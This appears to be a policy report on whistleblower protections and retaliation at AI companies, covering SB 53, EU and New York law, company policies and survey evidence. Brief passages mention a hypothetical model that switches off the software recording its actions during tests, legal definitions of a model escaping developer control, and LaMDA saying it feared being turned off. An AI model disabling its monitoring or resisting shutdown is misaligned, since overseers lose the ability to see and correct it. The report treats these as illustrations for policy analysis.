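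The remaining possibility is that companies change a decision when workers are hard to replace. This helps to explain why Google gave way over Project Maven, but Microsoft changed course in a year when it laid off about 15,000 people and fired some of the protesters.

### Staff bargaining power since 2018

Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) surveyed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers. It attributed their successes to a shared culture and to the strong bargaining power AI specialists had because they were few and in high demand. Belfield warned that both the culture and the bargaining power could weaken.

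Employees' influence and their ability to organise both seem to have weakened at Google. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told *Fortune* that layoffs had reduced employees' influence, and that companies hoped AI might replace some engineers. She also said that after Maven the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. One researcher said many colleagues had not heard of the 2026 letter.

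The number of signatures fell from over 4,000 to 1,000 even though the workforce grew. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in spring 2018 and more than 180,000 by the end of 2025, so signatures fell from nearly 5 percent of the workforce to about half a percent. Poor communication or changed opinions about military work may explain part of the fall, so it is not a measure of fear.

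Companies seem more willing to dismiss employees for occupying an office than for signing a letter, though a letter is also much easier to ignore. Google fired 28 employees in 2024 after protests against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and said the protesters had disrupted colleagues' work. Turner publicly called the Pentagon deal "shameful" but describes his departure as his own choice. In arguing that the conditions of 2018 no longer exist, The Next Web goes too far when it concludes from the Nimbus firings that Google will remove employees who object publicly.

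Leading AI researchers are still scarce and can find well-paid work elsewhere. But a threat to leave over military contracts is weaker when nearly every large competitor has signed one. Individual resignations also leave fewer critics inside the company. In the July 2026 letter, AI company employees asked the US government to act, which suggests that they did not expect to persuade their employers on their own.

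In May 2026, 98 percent of the Communication Workers Union members who voted at Google DeepMind in London backed a bid for union recognition. They wanted Google to restore its old weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2022) identifies three reasons workers give for having a say over AI: the systems affect them, they know the systems closely, and they should have some control over what they make. The DeepMind demands rest mostly on the third reason.

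Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks did not satisfy the organisers, and on 12 November two unions sought a ballot through the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles such disputes in Britain, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). One union official accused management of treating the employees' concerns as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had listened to the union's supporters and opponents and had acted in good faith.

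After a new British law gave unions access to workplaces, Google would reportedly let another union, Prospect, recruit in its offices (Stan 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). By 1 December, organisers expected a vote soon among about 1,200 DeepMind employees (Steinhorn 2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*).

If the union wins, Google will have to negotiate with it even when engineers are easy to replace. But the legal right to bargain in Britain covers only pay, hours and holiday, so Google could still refuse to talk about weapons. Employees would need to win a say over military contracts separately, perhaps by threatening to strike over pay.

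## What protects employees who raise concerns?

Whistleblower laws mostly protect employees who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worry AI employees don't involve breaking the law. California's general whistleblower law is typical. It bars employers from punishing people for reporting what they reasonably believe is a violation, but it does not cover warnings about a lawful product, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains.

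The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Laws for private companies generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates the gap with the Hugging Face break-in. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had seen the danger beforehand and warned a government body.

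### Frances Haugen and securities law

An employee can sometimes get around this gap by showing that the company misled its investors. Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in 2021, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to Congress, the *Wall Street Journal* and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. In one document, Facebook's researchers wrote that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure referred only to girls who already had such problems.

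Haugen's lawyers told the SEC that Facebook's public statements contradicted its own research. They took this approach because misleading shareholders is illegal, while running a product that makes teenagers unhappy is not clearly illegal. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said her disclosures painted a false picture of the company.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bars employers from retaliating against people who report to the SEC, and it lets the agency pay them 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in a large case. SEC rules also forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to block such reports. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers relied on those rules when they complained to the SEC that the company's agreements discouraged staff from contacting regulators. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

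But the SEC route depends on the company having misled investors. A company that tells investors its next model might be dangerous has not deceived them, so its employees may have less to report than those of a company that hides the risk. Employees who talk to the press are also less protected than those who report to the SEC. In a 2011 case against Boeing, a federal appeals court ruled that another securities law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, did not protect employees who had talked to a newspaper.

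### The four principles of the *Right to Warn* letter

The current and former employees who signed *A Right to Warn* in June 2024 wanted protection for warnings about lawful risks too. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- **Criticism:** a company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
- **Anonymous reports:** it will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
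- **Open discussion:** it will let current and former employees raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- **Disclosure as a last resort:** it will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle is the most demanding because it would let employees publish information that the company has a legal right to keep private. The signatories accepted that employees should not release this information needlessly, and that the principle should apply only until there is an adequate process for raising concerns anonymously.

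OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee. Google declined to comment. Neither company adopted all four principles. OpenAI had already largely met the first principle by changing its exit agreements, but its hotline sent reports to the company itself, whereas the signatories wanted a process that also reached regulators and independent experts.

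### California's SB 53

SB 53, the California bill that Encode campaigned for, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Several industry associations opposed it or wanted changes, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly. The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

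Any employee can report a breach of SB 53 itself, because California already protected reports of illegal acts. The law turns some voluntary promises into duties. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following it. Their employees can now report a gap between the published framework and daily practice as a violation.

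The law's new protection for warnings about dangers that break no law applies only to "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI expects this definition to include most people whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could limit it to a small safety team. Jacob Coxon trained models at Anthropic, so under the narrower reading he would have had less protection than a colleague who tested them. Contractors and outside evaluators are not covered at all.

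The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
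- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes most of the harms that concern AI ethics critics, such as a recruitment tool that discriminates against women. It also excludes a hacker's use of a model to attack a power grid, no matter how many people die. The telephone assistant could harm hundreds of callers without meeting the definition, because each misheard call would be a separate incident. The definition also does not cover lawful activity by the federal government, so Google employees who objected to the Pentagon contract could not have relied on it merely because they thought military use was dangerous.

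Even an employee worried about a kind of disaster the law covers may not know whether the law applies. Suppose she thinks a model has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people. The law does not specify whether 1 percent is enough to make the risk "material", so she will have to judge that herself before a court rules on it. LawAI fears that this uncertainty will discourage people from reporting.

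A covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses at least quarterly with officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing.

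The monthly update makes it harder for a company to acknowledge an employee's concern and then ignore it. But the law does not explicitly stop the company from trying to identify her. If only six people worked on a test, anonymity would give her little protection.

If the company punishes a covered employee for her report, she can sue. She must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. Martin's comparison with similar employees who kept quiet could help show whether it would have. The judge can temporarily block the punishment while the case continues, and must consider the punishment's chilling effect on other covered employees. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her lawyers'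 fees.

The fine for retaliation is up to $10,000 per violation, much less than the maximum of $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $10,000 is 0.002 percent of a year's revenue.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. Luskin (2025) also criticized the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but welcomed the secure reporting channel and the duty to tell employees about their rights. "Illusion" seems too harsh for a law that makes the company prove its reasons for acting against an employee, though employees outside the covered group have little protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

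### Europe and New York

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws. Article 87 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, extends this protection to people who report breaches of that act. The directive covers more people than SB 53, including contractors, job applicants, former employees, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer retaliation. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally respond within three months. Employees can also report directly to a public authority.

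The directive still requires a suspected breach, but the AI Act makes one easier to identify. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including serious threats to public safety. An employee who believes her company skipped this assessment can report a breach even if no accident has happened. If she only disagrees with a careful assessment, she may have nothing to report under the directive.

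European law also gives public disclosure more protection. An employee may go to the press if the authorities have not responded properly in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Revealing a trade secret is not automatically unlawful if she had reasonable grounds to think it was necessary to expose the breach.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it has no whistleblower section. The state's general labour law fills part of the gap by protecting employees and many contractors who tell a manager or public body about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. They must usually try in good faith to warn the employer before going to a public body. LawAI notes that this protection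 can apply to significant harm to one person, so it covers many dangers below SB 53's threshold.

### Bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would create a national rule similar to New York's. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with five senators from both parties. It would protect private-sector AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. It would also stop companies from forcing whistleblowers into private arbitration through agreements signed before the dispute. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley argued that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements were discouraging people from coming forward. Twenty-two organisations wrote in support of the bill.

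The bill has not become law, and PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities* lists it as still in committee. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that contained nearly identical protections and extended them to contractors. Congress passes the defence bill almost every year, so this was the proposal's best chance of a vote. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December, but its announcement does not mention the amendment. The Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan draft, also contains whistleblower protections.

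A newer, narrower bill would protect and reward people who tell the Federal Trade Commission about breaches of consumer protection or competition law. In Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), published on 9 October, the bill's sponsors cite Haugen as an example of the risks whistleblowers take. The bill could help an employee whose company lies to customers about a chatbot's safety, and she would not have to show that investors were misled. It would not help her if the company described a dangerous product honestly.

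### What the companies promise

Companies can promise employees more protection than the law requires. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, found that only OpenAI, of the seven AI companies it assessed, had published its full whistleblowing policy. For the others, outsiders had to rely on safety frameworks and general codes of conduct. The table compares five companies' public commitments as of 2025.

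| Company | Who receives a report | Who investigates | Disclosure outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Managers, specialist staff or an anonymous hotline | The company | Recognises the right to make legally protected reports to government |
| Anthropic | The officer responsible for its scaling policy, or directors if the report concerns that officer | The company | Non-disparagement clauses may not stop people raising safety concerns in public |
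| Google DeepMind | Managers, specialist staff or a helpline, under Google's general code | The company | No specific promise for public warnings about AI risks |
| Meta | Managers, specialist staff or a reporting line, under its general code | The company | No specific promise for public warnings about AI risks |
| xAI | Not specified in its risk framework | Not specified | Says staff may tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety |

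Anthropic's promise about public criticism was the broadest of the five, but it did not permit employees to publish confidential evidence. xAI's promise covered only imminent threats, which would exclude a warning about a model due for release in a year. None of the five promised an independent investigation, or protection for employees who give confidential evidence to a journalist as a last resort. Employees have less reason to trust a company's investigation of itself, even a fair one, when the complaint is about a launch that senior executives want.

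### One employee, four people she might tell

Suppose an engineer in California tests unreleased models for a large frontier developer. In 4 of 200 simulated tasks, a model switches off the software that records its actions. She believes the model could, after release, carry out a cyberattack by itself and cause more than $1 billion of damage. The company has followed its published framework, made no false statements, and decided to release the model next month. The company does not have to report the test results as an incident, because the tests were designed to provoke this behaviour. Her evidence is a set of test logs and a description of the training method, both confidential.

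She can tell her manager everything, including what is in the logs. She is probably a covered employee, so SB 53 protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe the danger is real, even if she turns out to be wrong. She would lose that protection if she expected only $300 million of damage and no serious injuries. She could instead use the anonymous channel, which requires only good faith. But LawAI points out that if the company identified and punished her, she would need to meet the stricter "reasonable cause" test to win a retaliation claim under SB 53.

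An employee can go to a regulator without telling their manager first. A confidentiality agreement cannot stop them from giving relevant information to the attorney general or a federal authority. It is safer to send only what supports the warning, because the company can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct, such as copying its entire code base. Going to a member of Congress is riskier because the term "federal authority" is undefined, and LawAI doubts that it necessarily includes legislators. Even an attorney general who believes the warning has no clear power to stop a lawful release.

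SB 53 does not protect an employee who sends logs to an outside evaluator on her own initiative, even though the evaluator may understand them better than a government lawyer. The law does not list evaluators among the people she can tell. If the company has hired METR to study the model and her job includes answering METR's questions, she can share whatever the company has authorised. OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 involved a dispute over this kind of contact. Constantin reported that House Democrats then asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Such a promise would help only if it specified which evaluators employees could talk to and what they could share.

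An employee who hasn't signed a non-disparagement agreement can tell a journalist that she thinks her company is being reckless, provided she reveals nothing confidential. SB 53 would not stop the company from dismissing her for this, though the company's own policy might. Giving the journalist internal logs is much riskier. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when people are in imminent danger, so the company could dismiss her and might sue her for breach of contract.

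She would be in a stronger position in New York if she could show a substantial and specific danger to public safety, because she would not need to prove that the damage might exceed $1 billion. In the European Union, she would first need to identify a suspected breach of the AI Act. If the company had told investors that its models never interfere with monitoring, she could also take the logs to the SEC.

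### Why some secrets should stay secret

The strongest reason for confidentiality is that a warning can help someone cause harm. If the engineer published the exact instructions that made the model disable its monitoring, a criminal could use them before the company fixed the fault. Details of a company's security could help a foreign government steal its model. Employees at AI companies who worry about theft, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did, have good reason to want strict rules on such information.

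Trade secrets deserve protection too, as the *Right to Warn* signatories agreed. Employees can also be wrong about a danger, and a company accused in public may be unable to defend itself without revealing more. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already makes a limited exception for people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. The engineer has no violation to report, so she would have to rely on SB 53.

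These arguments justify limiting who receives the evidence, but not withholding it from everyone. A regulator can read an attack method without publishing it. A supporter quoted by Senator Coons (2025) called the federal bill a "vital safety valve" for getting national security concerns to regulators. For this to work, officials must be able to understand the evidence and keep it safe. LawAI says California's agencies need more expertise, and that the state's external reporting channels do not guarantee anonymity or confidentiality.

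SB 53 already applies a similar compromise to the documents companies must publish. A developer can remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the omissions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A company could likewise publish an employee's warning and its response without the dangerous details, and let an independent reviewer read the rest.

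## How far can conclusions be drawn from the known cases?

The disputes over Timnit Gebru, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Jacob Coxon became public because somebody talked to a reporter, gave an interview or posted a message. Nobody outside the companies knows how many other concerns employees raised in the same years, or what happened to them. The known cases are therefore good evidence of what a company can do to a critic, but not of how often companies do it.

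### The concerns nobody hears about

Suppose employees at an AI company raise 100 concerns in a year. Managers settle 80 quietly, the employees drop 15, and 5 become public. Four of the five public critics lose their jobs for complaining. The table shows how two very different companies could produce the same headlines, so a newspaper reader who concludes that the company punishes 80 percent of its critics may be wrong.

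| What happens to the concern | Number | Critics punished at company A | Critics punished at company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled quietly | 80 | 0 | 12 |
| Dropped | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Made public | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **100** | **4** | **25** |

A quiet settlement means a manager fixed the fault at company A, but at company B it sometimes means an employee took a payment and signed a confidentiality agreement. More than half of the company B employees who dropped their concerns did so after a demotion. Someone who knows only the five public cases can conclude only that the company punished between 4 and 99 percent of its critics, a range so wide that it is almost uninformative.

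The public record probably exaggerates how often internal reporting fails, because employees tend to take concerns outside the company after managers have ignored them. Three-quarters of the recipients of SEC whistleblower awards had first tried to deal with the wrongdoing inside their organisations, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a 2025 campaign post by the whistleblower support group AIWI. But contracts and fear hide cases of retaliation. OpenAI's old exit agreements forbade people even to mention that the agreements existed, and many of those who declined interviews with Ali and colleagues cited non-disclosure agreements.

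Studying more famous cases does not solve the problem, even if they are chosen at random. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They found retaliation in 57 to 67 percent of the cases, depending on how the cases they could not classify are counted. Only 13 percent of the whistleblowers had reported anonymously. Beri and Baker warn that their sample includes only people whose reports succeeded and favours famous people, who are unlikely to be anonymous.

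A document that applies to everyone supports broader conclusions than even a detailed account of one dismissal, which is evidence mainly about that dismissal. One copy of OpenAI's exit agreement, for example, was evidence about the terms facing departing employees in general, including those who never spoke to a journalist.

### Surveys with a denominator

Surveys can include employees who never became famous. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American body that promotes ethics programmes, questioned more than 75,000 employees in 42 countries for its Global Business Ethics Survey, according to VCU's *Compliance Corner*. Jaclyn Jaeger writes that in the 2023 report, 46 percent of those who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, the same share as in 2020. The Initiative's *Barriers to a Speak-Up Culture and the Risks of a Silent Workforce* (2024) explains that the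 global results are medians, so 46 percent is the rate for a country in the middle of the range, not the rate among all surveyed employees who had reported misconduct.

In an earlier round of the survey, the rate was 29 percent in China and 74 percent in India, according to PR Newswire's *Global Workplace Survey*. A low rate may mean that employees reported only what they knew was safe to report, rather than that employers are kind.

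The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *State of Ethics & Compliance in Workplace* (2021) makes clear that the survey also measures retaliation as employees perceive it. Some employees will blame a bad appraisal on their complaint when they would have received it anyway, and others will never learn that a manager blocked their promotion because they complained. These mistakes lead to both overcounting and undercounting, and nobody can work out the size of either from the survey alone.

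Half of employees who witness misconduct do not report it, according to Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which is based partly on 1.2 million employee responses from 98 companies. Yet more than 85 percent of employees say they would, according to Ethisphere's *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture*. This gap is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people whether they would report misconduct. The reporting rate was higher in the United States in 2018, when 69 percent said they had reported misconduct they saw, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Global Workplace Survey* (2018). In Britain, Safecall's *The Employee Voice 2025* (2025) surveyed over 2,000 employees and found that 41 percent had witnessed unfair treatment, but only 23 percent reported it. Safecall sells whistleblowing services, so it benefits when employers worry about such figures.

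Two of these results can be combined in a rough calculation. If 100 people see misconduct, 50 report it and 46 percent of those suffer retaliation, then 23 people are punished and another 50 keep quiet. This is only an illustration, because the surveys asked different people different questions, but a retaliation rate on its own can mislead because it leaves out the people who keep quiet. If a company frightened half of the people who would have reported misconduct into silence, it could punish half as many people while its retaliation rate stayed the same.

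These figures apply only partly to AI companies. Surveys of misconduct mostly cover conduct that employees recognise as wrong, such as theft or harassment. An engineer who thinks a test was too short might not call it misconduct, even if she loses her job for objecting. AI specialists can also find new work more easily than most people, which should make them more willing to speak up, but they may have far more equity to lose.

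### Why more complaints can be a good sign

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) found reason to doubt that companies with fewer complaints are better run. They analysed nearly two million reports that employees had submitted through internal systems at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies.

Companies that used their internal whistleblowing systems more had fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements afterwards, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. An increase in use of one standard deviation, a measure of how much the companies typically differed, was associated with 3.8 percent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 9.1 percent less in total settlements. The association was stronger over three years.

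In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, a summary of their work, Stubben and Welch (2018) compare a teenager who brings problems to the family dinner table with one who doesn't. The first teenager's family hears about more problems but is better placed to handle them. Stubben and Welch also met executives whose goal was to receive no reports at all. NAVEX's *Whistleblowers are a sign of healthy companies* describes this goal as "not hard to accomplish" if employees are unaware of the reporting system or uncomfortable using it.

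The study has a large sample, but it cannot prove that the reports prevented lawsuits. Managers who encourage complaints may also pay people on time and keep fire exits clear, so their companies may face fewer lawsuits anyway. The data came from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems, so every company in the study had already bought one. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of AI safety, because people have little basis to sue over a dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone.

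Still, the finding is a reason not to rank AI companies by their public scandals. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) noted in Anthropic's favour that the company had "no known whistleblower or retaliation incidents publicly reported" since the institute's summer assessment. That could mean that Anthropic handled complaints well, that it received none, or that nobody spoke publicly.

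### What AI staff say

Large surveys of AI specialists have mostly covered their opinions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers on their attitudes to the technology. Such surveys cannot show how often employers punished people for voicing their opinions.

A survey by Movchan Agency addresses the question more directly. In October 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82 percent of the AI workers surveyed had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. Their reasons included fear of being blacklisted in the industry (42 percent) and fear of losing equity (40 percent).

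The 82 percent figure is weak evidence about safety complaints at the leading developers. "AI workers" is a broad description, and the question covered exaggerated sales claims as well as dangerous models. The figure also includes anyone who kept quiet about a concern even once in five years, as most employees probably have.

AIWI has designed a more relevant survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and plans to publish a report. The questions cover what stops people from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer, and AIWI checks whether they are genuine by including questions that only insiders should find easy. The anonymity may persuade frightened employees to take part, but people with a grievance are more likely than others to answer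 a whistleblowers' group. A company could reduce this bias by letting an independent researcher invite a random sample of its staff.

Some employees seem cautious even when their employer approves. Nearly a quarter of the first people to sign *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names, although OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Some may have feared their managers, and others may have disliked publicity. One insider told AIWI's campaigners to expect "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" from using official channels. If that is typical, the public record misses most retaliation, because the news rarely covers subtle penalties such as a dull assignment.

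The companies have better data than any outsider. AIWI wants them to track the number of reports they receive, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied the people who reported were. According to the campaign post, no major AI company had published such results as of mid-2025. The campaign met some resistance, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

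### When is a dismissal retaliation?

Companies regularly dismiss people, and some of those people will have complained about something. Suppose a company dismisses 5 percent of its staff each year for ordinary reasons. If 100 employees raise concerns, it will dismiss about five of them even if their complaints play no part in its decisions. If it dismisses 15, roughly ten dismissals need another explanation, but the total does not show which ten. The critics may also differ from their colleagues in other ways. An employee who already expects to lose her job, for example, risks less by complaining.

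Four kinds of record help to settle an individual case:

- **Timing:** a dismissal a week after a complaint is suspicious, but less so if emails show that the manager had begun the process a month earlier. A long gap proves little, since a manager can wait.
- **Comparable staff:** Martin's comparison works best with someone in a similar job under the same manager, but a small team may have nobody like that.
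- **Written reasons:** a reason that the company recorded at the time is worth more than one it gave after reporters called. If the reason keeps changing, it may be a pretext, though a company can discover real misconduct late.
- **Court findings:** a court can compel both sides to produce documents and question witnesses under oath. A settlement usually ends the case before a judge or jury decides what happened.

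The disputes over Google's and OpenAI's dismissals remain open largely because outsiders lack these records.

Even a court's answer depends on which law applies. Some laws require an employee to prove that she would have kept her job if she had not complained, a standard lawyers call "but-for" causation. Others, including SB 53, require her to prove only that her complaint contributed to the decision.

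The difference matters when a manager has two reasons for dismissing someone. Suppose an engineer complains about a safety test and also copies confidential files, and her manager dismisses her for both. If the manager would have dismissed her for the copying alone, she loses under the but-for test. Under SB 53, she could still win if she is a covered employee, her complaint is protected, and the company's proof falls short of that law's higher standard. The same facts could count as retaliation under one law and not under another. An employee who loses has failed to prove her case, but her loss is not a finding that the company treated her well.

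### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Some critics are wrong. In 2022 Google's Responsible AI group was testing chatbots based on LaMDA, a language model, for hate speech and other toxic output. Through this work, one of the group's researchers, Blake Lemoine, became convinced that the model was sentient, meaning it could perceive or feel things. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, he transcribed nine conversations and submitted an argument to Google. In one conversation, the chatbot described itself as a person and said it was afraid of being turned off.

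Google had substantial grounds to reject the claim that LaMDA was sentient. A language model learns from human writing, and people often write about their fears, so it could produce sentences about fear whether or not it felt anything. Suppose a sentient model would produce them 90 percent of the time and one without feelings 80 percent of the time. Someone who thought there was a 1 percent chance that LaMDA was sentient should raise that estimate to only about 1.1 percent after reading them. Fortune's *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (2022) reported that Google told Lemoine its ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and found "lots of evidence against" them. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired the year before and who had little reason to defend it, also rejected the claim, according to Engadget's *Google fires researcher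 who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*.

Lemoine went public, and Google put him on paid leave in June for breaking its confidentiality policy. Cabral (2022) reported in *Google fires software engineer Blake Lemoine* that the company fired him in July, calling his claims "wholly unfounded" and saying he had kept breaching the policy despite long discussions.

Whether Google treated Lemoine fairly is a separate question. It examined his argument and gave him an answer, which is more than Gebru got before her managers told her to withdraw her paper. But accounts differ on why Google put him on leave. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* attributes the leave to his hiring a lawyer for the chatbot and talking to a member of Congress, while Lodewick (2022), in *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*, says it followed his publication of the transcripts. Lemoine said he had only introduced the lawyer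 to LaMDA, and that LaMDA did the hiring. Google could easily defend punishing an employee for publishing internal transcripts, but punishing him for talking to a legislator, however odd the subject, would be harder to defend.

Good whistleblowing rules already separate the question of whether an employee's concern is correct from the question of whether the company retaliated. According to *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four AI companies told the Future of Life Institute that their policies protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, even if they are not certain. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also forbids retaliation for concerns raised in good faith. An employee can therefore be mistaken and still suffer retaliation, or be right about a danger and lose her job for a genuine offence, such as reading a colleague's medical records.

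A critic can be right about one thing and wrong about another. Prater (2022) reported in *Google's AI chatbot* that Lemoine also said LaMDA was racist and biased. That complaint was much closer to his group's work, and Google's evidence that the model had no feelings did not address it.
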